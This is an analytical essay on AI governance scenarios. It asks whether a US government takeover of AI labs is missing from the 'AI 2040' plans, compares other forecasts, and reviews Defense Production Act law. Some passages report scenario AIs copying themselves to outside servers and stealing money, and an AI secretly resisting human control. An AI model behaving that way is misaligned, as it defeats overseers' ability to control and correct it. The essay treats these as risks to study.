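In AI 2040's trunk, AI companies are on course to build superintelligence in 2030. By the 2028 election the subject is so prominent that both presidential candidates "try out increasingly dramatic ideas on the campaign trail". Paul Roetzer of SmarterX, an AI education company, expects the political fight to arrive on that schedule even if the rest of the story doesn't. The new president then has five plans to choose from, which Timewell, a Japanese company, also describes in its column on the scenario:

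- Plan A is a coordinated slowdown, which the United States and China agree on and verify.
- Plan B is to fight China by sabotaging its AI projects.
- Plan C is to "burn the lead", or spend part of America's head start on safety work.
- Plan D is to race at full speed.
- Plan S is to shut down frontier AI development indefinitely.

The plans differ mainly in how much time they allow for making AI safe and where that time comes from. Plan A gains about ten years through an agreement, Plan B gains time by slowing China down, and Plan C uses America's existing lead. Plan D adds no time, and Plan S has no end date. The letters seem to come from Ryan Greenblatt, one of the scenario's writers, who in October 2025 ranked plans A to D by how much political will each would need.

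Four of the five plans are defined by what America does about China or about its lead over China. Only Plan S is aimed at the concerns of a president who worries mostly about jobs or the power of tech companies. The reader who missed the takeover option made a related point about the trunk in a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog. He argues that the story assumes political leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's picture of a race to superintelligence by 2028, and that in this picture AI policy is inseparable from China policy. He thinks most politicians see these as two different subjects.

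The alternatives also get much less space than Plan A. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement on the forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo says that he went into less detail on plans such as B and S and ended them without a definite outcome. The team also says there that Plan S is a serious proposal and "might even be better than Plan A". A plan worked out year by year is hard to compare with one that stops halfway. The difference in detail could favour either plan, because writing out Plan A exposed problems that the team then had to fix, while the sketch of Plan S shows neither its problems nor their solutions.

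One reader asked why Plan S didn't include enhancing human intelligence, so that smarter people could later work on making AI safe. Kokotajlo replied that it seemed less important to him than to others, and that he was reluctant to dwell on a topic that would "raise a lot of hackles". The second reason is understandable for a document meant to persuade, but it is unrelated to how likely or useful the idea is, and nobody could have guessed it from the scenario.

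Even people close to the project don't regard the scenario's five plans as the full list. A staff member at Lightcone, which worked on the scenario for months, prefers either Plan S or what he calls "Plan A*". Plan A* would heavily restrict the supply of computing power but let research on better algorithms continue, and he thinks it could often gain 15 to 30 years. Another participant counts Plan A* among roughly five plans that can compete with the published Plan A.

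### The case for a takeover branch

The reader gives several reasons to include a government takeover in the story. He says the DPA and past nationalisations supply the legal authority, and that American politics has produced more drastic measures, such as the ban on alcohol, which many of the people involved probably disliked. He also expects two candidates competing over a salient and unpopular industry to try to outdo each other's promises. He argues that the simplest promise wins, and that taking over the companies "simply outflanks anything else".

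His last argument concerns the deal with China. Leaders would have no reason to make the deal unless they believed that superintelligence was coming and was dangerous, and he doubts that leaders who believed this would leave superintelligence to private companies. He therefore expects a president who signs the deal to take over the labs.

The argument about the campaign is the strongest of these because it uses the scenario's own trunk. The scenario has both candidates proposing "increasingly dramatic ideas", so it needs to explain why those ideas stop short of a takeover. The argument about alcohol only shows that drastic measures are possible.

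A deal with China makes some form of tight control more likely, but it doesn't require a government takeover of the labs. A president can believe that superintelligence is dangerous and still think that state-run labs would be worse, or that strict rules for private ones would be enough. State control could even make a deal less stable. In the LessWrong discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, one participant considers a regime in which the American and Chinese governments both know how to build superintelligence cheaply and keep the method from the public. Either government could then break the agreement in secret. Plan A tries to prevent this by requiring companies to publish their research. A government could also publish its own labs' research, but it would be under strong pressure to classify it. However, a government that runs its own labs can promise to stop them without worrying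 about lawsuits.

The reader is right that the list of five plans omits a takeover of the companies, since none of the plans is defined by who controls them. Plan A clearly keeps them private. The passage Axios quotes describes "multiple companies across multiple countries" moving slowly towards superintelligence. thezvi predicts that most people will take away five points from the document, which concern slowing down, China, monitoring computing power, threats to destroy it, and how fast everything still moves. Someone who knew the plan only from these points would not think about who owns the labs.

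Plan B may be an exception. According to a secondhand account, the United States in that branch combines its AI work into a single national project under the president. If so, the scenario contains something like a government takeover of the labs, but only as part of a fight with China. A reader could easily conclude that a government takes over its labs only to attack a rival, and never to keep an agreement or stop development.

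### What the authors say about nationalisation

The authors haven't answered the reader directly, but they have discussed nationalisation with another critic, Séb Krier, who used to work for the UK government. Krier accused them of treating "de facto" nationalisation as the best response to AI. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that they don't propose nationalising the companies and don't consider it optimal. Under Plan A, private companies would continue to do the safety research, regulators would ban the most obviously dangerous methods, and there would be more companies at the frontier than now.

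Krier's label is too strong if nationalisation means government ownership. But Plan A limits computing power, bans some kinds of research and forces companies to publish their methods, which it concedes would cut profits dramatically. These controls are soft nationalisation in the usual sense, although the government would not decide everything a lab develops and releases.

Krier also worries that the plan gives the state the tools for repression. The authors reply that the state already has them. They say a president can "hijack a company using the DPA" whenever he wants, or destroy its revenue by using export controls to block the release of its models. They ask how Plan A could give him more power than that.

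Neither statement tells us how likely a takeover is. That the authors don't propose one is a fact about their recommendation, and a president may do it anyway. The claim about the DPA concerns what a president could do, which is only part of the probability:

P(takeover) = P(president attempts it) × P(it succeeds | president attempts it)

If the claim about the DPA is right, the second term is high. The claim doesn't address the first term, which the reader's argument about the campaign was meant to raise. It also makes the omission harder to defend, because it rules out the defense that a takeover was too impractical to include.

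The claim is also in tension with the footnote in AI 2027 about a "political and legal nightmare". Both can be true, since commandeering one company may be easier than taking data centres from five, and a president can have a legal power but face serious political and legal trouble if he uses it. But that trouble would affect both whether he tries and whether he succeeds, so it matters which description is more accurate.

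The plan's purpose is a better reason for leaving takeover out of the recommendation. In their summary of an interview with Kokotajlo on the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, Rodriguez and Cox list the plan's aims as buying time to make AI safe, sharing the benefits, and keeping unprecedented power out of a few hands. A takeover could well serve the first aim while defeating the third. This is a good reason not to recommend one, but it leaves open what happens to Plan A if the winner of the 2028 election has promised a takeover.

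### A sixth plan or a separate axis

Because the reader imagines a takeover with or without a shutdown, it looks more like a separate axis than a sixth plan. Here is each of the five plans with private and with government-controlled labs:

| Plan | Companies keep control of their labs | Government takes over the labs |
|---|---|---|
| A: deal with China | Regulators in both countries limit what companies may train | Each government limits its own labs and lets the other inspect them |
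| B: fight China | Companies build AI while the government sabotages China's projects | A national project builds AI while the government sabotages China's |
| C: burn the lead | The leading company has to accept a delay | The president can order the delay, and merging the labs may make the lead longer |
| D: race | Companies race one another as well as China | A single American project races China |
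| S: shut down | Companies exist but may not train new systems | The government owns idle labs and could restart them |

All ten combinations make sense, and the two columns differ in every row, most of all for Plan C. With private labs, Plan C fails if the leading company won't give up its lead or if a rival uses the pause to overtake it. With government labs, it depends on what one president wants. For Plan S, the reader thinks a government takeover of the labs would serve a shutdown even better. It would certainly make the shutdown easier to enforce at first, but it would also leave the means to restart AI development with a government that might one day feel threatened by China.

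So takeover is an axis when the president chooses a plan, but during the campaign, a few months earlier, it can also be an option. A candidate could promise to take over the AI companies instead of promising a tax, a licensing law or a ban, and could do so without having any policy on China. The tree then needs a node at the election, before the choice among the five plans. A winner who had made that promise would choose a plan with the labs already under government control, or with the companies fighting the takeover in court.

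Two columns are still too few to describe government control. AI 2027 shows several degrees of it, starting with security requirements in a contract and moving on to military and intelligence staff inside the company, a joint committee, and the forced sale of computing power. Full nationalisation appears as the option in the memo. A committee with officials in half the seats and a state-owned laboratory would both count as government involvement, but only the laboratory would let the president start or stop a training run on his own authority. An author adding this axis to AI 2040 could take its values from the group's earlier work.

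### Fixed pathways, selective optimism and slow progress

Krier also objects to the whole method. He argues that a scenario fixes its assumptions early, and readers then have to think within the pathways it offers. It is fairly easy to design one that favours a particular outcome, and the detail can make it seem more coherent than it is. Instead of a step-by-step plan, he would prefer a strategy that keeps many options open.

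*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* disagrees on each point. Its authors found it very difficult to write a coherent scenario with a chosen outcome, because ideas they liked kept turning out to be inconsistent with other parts of the story. They don't expect events to follow the plan exactly, any more than the planners of the Normandy landings did. They describe Plan A as highly iterative, because the plan gives companies and governments ten more years to experiment and change course.

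They are right about flexibility, because a plan that allows ten years of trial and error leaves more options open than a race that ends in 2030. But their point about coherence doesn't answer Krier's complaint about pathways. Checking that the parts of a story fit together removes bad versions of that story, but it won't show that a different story, such as one with state-run labs, would have been just as coherent.

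In his response, Krier identifies two missing branches. The first is that Plan A's incentives might push the race to a more dangerous level, between states. The authors answer that countries with mechanisms for slowing down would be in a better position than they are now. This seems right as long as the mechanisms work, and a branch in which one side cheats would test that. The second is that superintelligence might not come as a single entity with drives of its own. Krier says that the scenario contains little about alternatives such as those of the researcher Eric Drexler. The authors reply that their story has many AI systems with many different goals, which addresses his doubt about a single entity but not his doubt about drives.

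Richard Ngo has criticised the plan for selective optimism, a criticism thezvi treats as one of the main points in the debate. The clearest example is the stipulation that America makes only good choices, which Scott Alexander describes in Astral Codex Ten. Some optimism like this is unavoidable, because a recommendation has to assume that somebody follows it. Alexander also reports that Kokotajlo justified the plan to him as a floor, so that when a politician offers another AI policy, people can ask whether it leads to an outcome as good.

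That is a fair use of the document, provided that government takeover gets the same favourable treatment. A wise and determined government might run AI labs quite well. An ordinary government might run them badly, but it might also let companies capture the regulator that Plan A depends on. Comparing a well-run Plan A with an ordinary government's takeover would therefore prove very little. If the document rejects takeover out of distrust of governments with that much power, the same distrust should extend to the officials who decide which research to ban.

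Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, pointed out that AI 2040 also has no branch in which AI progress is slow. All five plans start from a trunk where superintelligence is about a year away when the president chooses, so a slow-progress branch would have to split off earlier. If superintelligence would not arrive until 2040 even without a treaty, Plan A's limits on computing power and forced publication of research would still burden the companies heavily, but they would improve safety much less than if it were close.

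The authors repeat to Krier that they have argued at length elsewhere for expecting rapid progress. If they are right, a slow world is unlikely, but it may still be worth a branch. One can also defend Plan A by arguing that needless caution in a slow world does less harm than being unprepared in a fast one. This is plausible, and it could justify choosing the plan without knowing which world we are in. But how much less harm depends on what the plan does to a slow world, which the scenario doesn't describe.

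*AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario, has the same gap but quantifies it. It says the progress it describes for 2027 could plausibly happen up to about five times slower or faster. At a fifth of the speed, the committee would vote on Agent-4 around the end of 2030, under whoever won the 2028 election.

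## How do other AI scenarios treat government control of the labs?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee of an AI lab, included a government AI project in the main line of his 2024 forecast. In 2025, two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, made such a project one of four branches. A European think tank and the British government have each published five scenarios that mention government control without giving it its own branch.

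### A government project as the trunk

In *IV. The Project*, an essay in the series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will have some form of artificial general intelligence (AGI) project by 2027 or 2028. AGI is AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people can. He calls his main claim descriptive, meaning that he expects the project to happen whether or not it is a good idea.

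In "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner expects the US government to react to AI as it did to Covid. In late February 2020 almost nobody took the virus seriously, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved spending worth more than 10 percent of GDP. The government took longer to act on the atomic bomb. Albert Einstein wrote to the president in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for his research, and the full-scale effort didn't begin until December 1941. If AI follows this pattern, officials will do little until something frightens them, such as a system that helps novices make biological weapons, or the discovery that Chinese spies have infiltrated the leading labs.

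Aschenbrenner gives several reasons why the response would be a government project instead of a set of rules. A private company probably can't protect its AI systems from a determined foreign state, because that takes vetted staff, constant monitoring and guarded data centres. Superintelligence would be a weapon, and a chief executive who controlled it might be able to overthrow the government. Competing labs would rush through the most dangerous period, when hard decisions about safety would come too fast for regulators. He also thinks only a government could lead the democracies in a race with authoritarian powers and stop hostile states from building superintelligence.

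These are mostly reasons for wanting a government project. They support a forecast only if officials come to see superintelligence as Aschenbrenner does. He is sure they will, but his historical evidence doesn't justify that much confidence. He chose two cases in which the government did act, and the Covid response he describes consisted of closures and spending, which shows that Washington can move quickly but not that it takes over companies. Even a vital weapon can come from a private company. As he mentions, Boeing made the B-29 bomber, a more expensive wartime project than the atomic bomb, in partnership with the military.

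Aschenbrenner doesn't commit to one form for the project, and he says it needn't involve literal nationalisation. The government could work with the labs as it does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or the labs could merge more or less voluntarily into a joint venture with cloud companies and the state. Only some of these arrangements would be a government takeover, because even a large customer doesn't have the final say over everything its supplier develops and releases. Other parts of his forecast are easier to check. He expects a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure location and Congress to pay for a trillion-dollar computing cluster.

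His tree has no branch in which the government stays out. He leaves open when it steps in, which allies join, and whether it runs the project well. He would prefer an early start, because setting up a merged lab and proper security takes a couple of years, and a late intervention might come after the systems it was supposed to protect have been stolen. He allows that regulation may suit a world where AI develops more slowly, but he doesn't explore that scenario.

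Aschenbrenner therefore dismisses almost all other work on AI governance as a sideshow. That would be reasonable only if the government project were close to certain. If its probability were 60 percent, there would still be a 40 percent chance of no project, and regulation and the labs' own rules would then matter a great deal. Aschenbrenner's trunk prepares readers for private labs no better than AI 2040 prepares them for state-run labs.

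Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed. In June 2026, the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* described frontier development as dominated by a few private American companies, alongside Chinese ones that it considers effectively public-private partnerships. It said it was uncertain whether decisions would stay in the private sector. It also described US policy as having shifted from safety towards growth with little regulation, whereas Aschenbrenner's argument depends on the opposite.

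The technical side of his forecast has held up better. He expected AI to beat PhDs at raw problem-solving by about 2025 or 2026, and the office reports that systems now outperform PhD-level experts on some open-ended science questions. He also expected alarming demonstrations, possibly of autonomous hacking, and in 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported a Chinese espionage campaign in which AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. By mid-2026 these events had led to military contracts but not to a merged national lab. For the full prediction to come true, the research team's relocation and the merger would still have to happen within about two years, though the defence contracts could be counted as a start.

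### A national project as one branch of four

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, sort about 400 research questions under four scenarios:

- Light-Touch resembles the present, with private companies developing AI and governments intervening little.
- In the US National Project, the government becomes heavily involved in AI development, races towards superintelligence and tries to gain control over AI worldwide.
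- In Threat of Sabotage, the United States and China hold back each other's AI by threatening to disrupt any project that goes too far.
- In Off Switch and Halt, countries build the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI development, and eventually use them.

Barnett and Scher work on MIRI's technical governance team and favour the halt. They took the other scenarios largely from existing debates instead of combining variables systematically. The National Project comes from Aschenbrenner and from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, while Threat of Sabotage resembles a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues.

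Barnett and Scher consider the National Project extremely dangerous and don't endorse it. They include it because others promote it prominently and they think it fairly likely, and they look for ways to make it "marginally safer". The AI Futures Project could have treated a government takeover the same way in AI 2040. Its objection to nationalisation explains why it doesn't recommend a takeover, but Barnett and Scher objected more strongly to their National Project and still gave it a branch.

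They call their diagram a rough tree, although its branches can rejoin. Their text describes these transitions:

| From | To | What causes the change |
|---|---|---|
| Light-Touch | US National Project | AI becomes important to national security and the government steps in |
| Light-Touch | Off Switch and Halt | World leaders and companies decide to build the means to stop |
| Light-Touch or US National Project | Threat of Sabotage | Rivals grow worried, and weak security lets them interfere |
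| US National Project | Off Switch and Halt | The government recognises that its strategy is too dangerous |
| Threat of Sabotage | Off Switch and Halt | Mutual surveillance develops into an agreement with verification |

The move from a national project to a halt is especially relevant to AI 2040. A president with a government AI project could later close it or give it up in a negotiation, so a takeover can be a step toward a shutdown. Barnett and Scher therefore ask how the people running such a project would recognise that it had become too dangerous, and which exit options they should prepare in advance.

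The diagram assumes that the world avoids catastrophe at each step, and Barnett and Scher say openly that it omits the many ways to fail. This matters for anyone who adds probabilities. Suppose Light-Touch leads to a National Project or an Off Switch with equal probability, and the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent in the National Project and 10 percent with the Off Switch. The surviving branches then have these probabilities:

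National Project without catastrophe = 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30

Off Switch without catastrophe = 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45

The total is 0.75, so the National Project makes up 40 percent of the surviving worlds, although half of all worlds enter it. The remaining 0.25, the probability of catastrophe, does not appear. The more dangerous a branch is, the more a diagram of survivors understates how often the world enters it. Barnett and Scher's diagram has no probabilities, so it avoids this error, but a reader who saw only the diagram would see a way forward from every scenario.

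The risk ratings cover some of what the diagram omits. Light-Touch and the National Project are both rated "high" for the risk of losing control of AI. The National Project is rated lower for misuse ("low" instead of "high"), but higher for war and for bad lock-in, such as a lasting authoritarian regime ("high" instead of "mid" for both). The two people who made these ratings want a halt, and they rate it "low" on every risk except lock-in. Because they reject both private and government development, their comparison of those two is easier to trust.

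The National Project scenario doesn't isolate the effect of government control, because it also includes a race for dominance. The high risk of war may come mainly from the race. None of the four scenarios separately covers a government that takes over its labs and then keeps to an international limit.

Barnett and Scher also describe a milder form of government involvement, in which officials require labs to have security good enough to keep out foreign states, and help them achieve it, but leave chief executives or boards in charge of everything else. This weakens Aschenbrenner's argument because it would deal with espionage without a government project. Barnett and Scher doubt that the arrangement would last once private AI systems could design new weapons of mass destruction, so they would probably agree with Aschenbrenner about where events are heading, if not about the date.

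### Nine parameters without an owner

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) published its finished set of scenarios, *The future of AI*, in July 2025. It has five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Takeoff), each with two endings. Two variables organise the set: whether AI progress is gradual or fast, and whether one dominant actor controls advanced AI or several compete.

To choose the variables for its morphological analysis, the team began with 25 parameters that could change major decisions about policy, investment or research. It then looked for parameters that were as causally independent as possible, and set aside those that mostly acted through another parameter or followed from one. Nine remained:

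- AI agents that can reliably do ordinary office tasks
- AI that speeds up AI research at least threefold
- Safeguards that prevent large-scale misuse
- A method of keeping AI aligned with its developer's goals even when humans can no longer judge its work
- An American lead over China of less than a year
- One developer at least a year ahead of all others
- Powerful open-weight models
- An escalating rivalry between the United States and China
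- A binding international agreement on AI safety

Government control of the labs is neither one of CFG's nine parameters nor one of the thirteen it lists as rejected, which range from public backlash to a Chinese move on Taiwan. Three of the nine mention government projects, but treat them the same as private ones. In one, the leading American developer can be a company, a government initiative or a partnership between the two. In another, the front-runner can be a company, a government or an international consortium. The third counts nationalisation, along with large investments, as a possible sign of rivalry.

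The organising variable of "one dominant actor" has the same gap, since the actor could be a corporation or a state. CFG's method allowed any story to include the nationalisation of a lab, but never required that possibility to be considered.

CFG may have seen nationalisation as a consequence of rivalry, in which case its test for causal independence would have excluded control of the labs as a separate parameter. CFG doesn't discuss the question, so this is inferred from how it defines rivalry. The exclusion would be reasonable if governments took over labs only to outpace a rival, but a president might also do so because voters disliked the companies or because a treaty required tight control.

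Government power does appear inside the stories. In Silicon Blackmail, one ending of Big AI, government intervention strengthens private control of AI. The US president bars cloud companies from hosting the training of large open-weight models. Five American companies come to dominate the market, and some of them later threaten to leave Europe in a dispute over regulation.

Diplomacy comes closer to a government takeover of the labs. After an AI system called Nova copies itself to outside servers and starts stealing money, Washington and Beijing eventually agree to stop their companies from releasing more capable models to the public. Both let development continue inside the labs, whereas a takeover would also give them control over what the labs build.

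In the Licensed Utopia ending, the European Union proposes moving the most advanced models into secure public facilities, where companies could use them only through an interface. The licensed companies and other states object that this would stall innovation, and negotiations continue. The proposal takes up only a few sentences, but it is an example of governments seeking physical control of AI systems to make an international agreement safer, with no race involved.

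In Arms Race, a state-backed training run produces a leap in automating AI research. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) at first assumed that state-backed competition would lead to open conflict. Its outside experts suggested a long standoff instead, so it added that as a second ending. The 20 experts included Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, so CFG's scenarios are not a fully independent check on their work.

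### State control that rises with AI capability

In 2023, the Government Office for Science wrote its first AI scenarios for 2030. It chose five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gave 32 combinations. It removed those that seemed implausible or incoherent and asked experts to vote on the remaining 13. The experts picked five.

The 2026 edition has six uncertainties: capability, distribution and model access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. Labour displacement used to be part of adoption. The office rewrote all five stories, but four correspond to earlier ones, so the set still reflects the old vote. Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 for every uncertainty. The office doesn't estimate how likely the scenarios are.

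The notes on distribution and model access mention nationalisation as one way governments might become more involved. The scale for that uncertainty runs from a few companies and countries at the frontier to many, so it measures concentration, not ownership. The next table compares two of the scores with who controls the leading American labs.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Control of the leading American labs |
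|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | Private companies |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | Private companies, with strong European and Chinese competitors |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | Private companies that the government steers through policy |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | Two private companies that the government steers through policy |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | A public-private partnership |

Transformation Economy and Take-Off have almost the same distribution score, although private companies run the leading labs in Transformation Economy and a partnership with the state runs them in Take-Off. In Take-Off, China has fully nationalised its AI sector, and the US government gets the best systems first. Its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance get limited access several months later, and the public waits several months more. Take-Off doesn't specify whether officials or executives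 have the final say within the partnership, so the arrangement may or may not be a full government takeover.

In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, the US government uses "a range of policy levers" to influence the companies without taking full ownership, which is what soft nationalisation usually means. The outlook to 2040 for Transformation Economy also includes an explicit takeover branch, though only in a few lines, in which the United States could nationalise its leading companies and restrict access to their systems.

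Government control increases with capability in every row. No scenario has a government taking over the labs while AI progress is slow, and none leaves the most powerful AI entirely to private companies. This is plausible because more powerful AI gives governments more reason to act, but it makes the set less useful for judging the effects of a takeover. Take-Off also contains an arms race and an AI system that secretly resists human control, so a civil servant reading it couldn't tell how much of the trouble the partnership caused.

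The government has the same levers in both middle scenarios, but international cooperation has the highest possible score in Augmented Growth and the lowest in Transformation Economy. So in the office's view, at least, soft nationalisation can happen without a breakdown in cooperation.

The office excluded interventions by the British government so that departments could test their own policies against the scenarios. That exclusion doesn't cover a US takeover of the labs, because for a British official it is a chance event. The office also recommends testing plans against unexpected shocks, and a sudden US takeover would be a good one. Its own examples concern failed safety checks, large companies falling behind, and unexpected worldwide agreement on standards.

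Users of a scenario set can narrow it further. The Department of Health and Social Care wanted to assume advanced AI, so it adapted only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. The US government has some control over the labs in all three, so the department's selection left out any scenario without such control.

### Trunk, branch, detail or absent

The next table puts the four works beside AI 2027 and AI 2040, in order of date.

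| Work | Purpose | Place of government control | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness, 2024 | Forecast | Trunk | The government has some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028 |
| AI 2027, April 2025 | Forecast | Detail within a branch | The president rejects nationalisation in the trunk and merges the labs in the slowdown ending |
| Barnett and Scher, May 2025 | Research agenda | Branch | The US National Project is one of four scenarios |
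| CFG, July 2025 | Exploration for policymakers | Detail within branches | Governments limit releases in Diplomacy and back a training run in Arms Race |
| Government Office for Science, June 2026 | Exploration for UK departments | Detail within branches | The US government steers the companies in two scenarios and joins a partnership with them in a third |
| AI 2040, July 2026 | Recommendation | Absent from the list of options | Plan B may include a national project |

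The sources explain some of these differences. Aschenbrenner says he is describing what will happen. Barnett and Scher say they include the National Project because it is prominent and fairly likely. The AI Futures Project stated its objection to nationalisation in reply to a critic, not as its reason for choosing five plans. The explanations that follow are inferences.

CFG and the Government Office for Science write largely for officials in Europe and Britain, who can't take over an American lab. Those officials care about whether they can still use the best AI systems, and either an American company or the American government could cut them off. This may be why both works pay more attention to concentration and access than to ownership. Barnett and Scher write for the US national security community. Some of its members might have to run a national project, so Barnett and Scher ask how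 to run one and how to get out of it.

A document's purpose does not fully explain whether it includes a branch for government control of the labs. Barnett and Scher recommend a course of action, as does the AI Futures Project, but only Barnett and Scher give a government project its own branch. Their format may have made this easier, because adding a scenario to a research agenda takes a list of questions, while adding a plan to AI 2040 takes a story. But AI 2040 gives some of its alternatives only a sketch, and it could have done the same for a government takeover.

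Publication dates explain even less, since AI 2027, Barnett and Scher's agenda and CFG's scenarios came out within about four months of one another and treat government control in three different ways. The dates within the scenarios matter more. AI 2040 keeps the labs private until the president chooses a plan in 2029, so its trunk assumes that the government project Aschenbrenner predicted hasn't happened on schedule. If he turns out to be right, the president will inherit that project, and all five plans will wrongly assume that the labs are still private.

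Several of these works don't treat ownership as a separate axis, but this is only weak evidence that ownership doesn't matter, because the works influenced one another. Barnett and Scher borrowed from Aschenbrenner, CFG consulted some of AI 2027's writers, and at least two people advised both CFG and the British government.

The works may also tend to link government control to a race against China, as in Aschenbrenner's project, the US National Project and Take-Off. The brief or partial exceptions are the merger in AI 2027's slowdown ending, the European proposal in Licensed Utopia, and the policy levers in Augmented Growth. The reader of AI 2040 was thinking of a different case, in which a president signs a deal with China and takes over the labs because of that deal.

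## How plausible is a US government takeover of AI labs?

A government takeover of American AI labs is plausible enough to deserve a branch in a scenario that runs to 2040, but there is too little evidence to give it a precise probability. No takeover had happened by early December 2026, but the defence secretary had reportedly threatened to commandeer Anthropic's technology, and the president had said he might take shares in Anthropic and OpenAI.

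A president's decision to attempt a takeover depends largely on politics, but also on the law, because a president who expects to lose in court is less likely to try. The law matters more to whether the attempt succeeds.

### Six forms of government control

A takeover gives officials the final say over what a lab develops and releases, and only some kinds of government control do that.

| Form | What the government can decide | Is it a takeover? |
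|---|---|---|
| Procurement conditions | What a lab must do to keep a federal contract | No, because the lab can give up the contract |
| Licensing and export controls | Which systems a lab may train, release or sell abroad | Only if officials can refuse anything for any reason |
| Compelled priority under the DPA | Whose orders the lab must fill first | Not usually, but it is if the orders take up nearly all the lab's computing power |
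| Equity stake | Whatever the shares' votes and vetoes allow | Only with a majority of votes or a veto over research and releases |
| Single centralised project | What gets built, where and by whom | Yes |
| Full ownership | Everything an owner can decide | Yes |

Procurement is the easiest case, because even a very large defence contract is not a takeover as long as the lab controls which models it deploys. In March 2026 a developer asked OpenAI whether its government contracts would force it to give the Defense Department access to any AGI it built. Katherine Mulligan, who runs the company's national security partnerships, said no, adding, "We control which models we deploy," in an exchange reposted on SoylentNews.

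The forms of takeover can be ordered from mild to total by the size of the government's claim on the company, but a larger claim doesn't always bring more control. The votes and vetoes attached to a stake matter more than its size. In August 2025 the government invested $8.9 billion in the chipmaker Intel for about 9.9 percent of its shares and got no seat on the board, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. An official who licenses training runs would have far more say over a lab than that. The government also has a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, listed in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Another company owns U.S. Steel, but this special share lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters.

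A licence also gives officials less power than a takeover would. They can refuse a training run, but they can't order a lab to build a weapon. The power to refuse is enough for a president who wants to shut AI development down, but not for one who wants to race China.

### What the Defense Production Act permits

Congress passed the DPA in 1950, early in the Korean War. Its strongest surviving power lets the president require a company to accept contracts he considers necessary for national defence and to fill them ahead of other orders. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities. A separate part of the Act provides money through loans, purchases and promises to buy.

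Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes an extreme use of the power to allocate, in which the government could claim so much computing capacity for its own project that nobody else could train a frontier model. The state would then take over the companies' most important work, even though shareholders would still own the companies. She finds that a literal reading of the Act appears to allow this, but notes that its feasibility is contested, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

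The Act has limits that matter for AI. It excludes contracts of employment, so the president cannot use it to make researchers work for him. If many of them resigned, the government would have the computers and the existing models but might struggle to build better models. The president also cannot control the general distribution of a material unless he finds that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption to the civilian market.

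Under the Commerce Department's rules for priority orders, unless the department directs otherwise, a company may turn down an order for something it doesn't supply or from a buyer who won't accept its usual terms of sale. It may also refuse to sell something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. An unreleased model that a lab uses for its own research fits that description quite well. The department could override these exceptions, and a court would then have to decide whether the Act itself allows this.

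The DPA no longer lets the president take a company's property, because Congress let the 1950 act's requisition power lapse in 1953. The AI Futures Project's claim that a president can "hijack a company using the DPA" whenever he wants therefore overstates the law, though it describes his bargaining power more convincingly. Wilfully defying a valid order is a crime punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, so a chief executive may comply rather than challenge the order in court.

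Presidents have recently stretched the Act mainly to spend money. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, calls it a general-purpose tool that administrations of both parties use to subsidise favoured industries. In October 2026 Donald Trump declared petroleum production and refining essential to national defence. According to Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026), this let the defence department make purchases and give financial support. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026) reports that the administration wanted to lower fuel prices. If lowering fuel prices counts as national defence, advanced AI surely does too. But companies have little reason to sue over subsidies they receive, so this history gives little idea of how courts would treat an order to hand over a lab's computers.

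### The steel seizure and the duty to pay

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills because a strike was about to stop production. He relied on his general powers as president. On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3, and the mills went back to their owners after 55 days.

Truman had other options, including the power to requisition property that the DPA still contained, but his lawyers told the court that the procedure was too slow and cumbersome for the emergency. A few years earlier, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and had decided against it. In an opinion that later courts have often followed, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his action and weakest when he acts against its will,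 and he put the steel seizure in the weakest category.

A president who wanted to take over the AI labs would therefore be in a strong position if Congress passed a new law, and a much weaker one if it didn't, though he might still try. The government held the mills for almost two months before the court ruled, which would be a long time in a scenario where AI systems are speeding up AI research. Even if a court made the government return a company's buildings, it couldn't reverse a training run or remove what officials had learned about how a model works.

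The Fifth Amendment also forbids the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation", which courts usually measure by market value. OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion in the autumn of 2026, CoinGape reports. That is twice the $700 billion that Congress authorised for the Troubled Asset Relief Program, the main fund for the financial rescues of 2008, for just one lab. This requirement doesn't prevent a takeover, because owners can sue for the money afterwards, but it makes full ownership extremely expensive.

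Regulating an AI lab costs the government much less than buying it. Courts seldom require compensation for a rule that lowers a company's value but leaves the owners with a business. If a limit on computing power halved a lab's value, the government would probably owe nothing, whereas buying half of it would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. A government that cares more about control than profits therefore has good reason to start with regulation.

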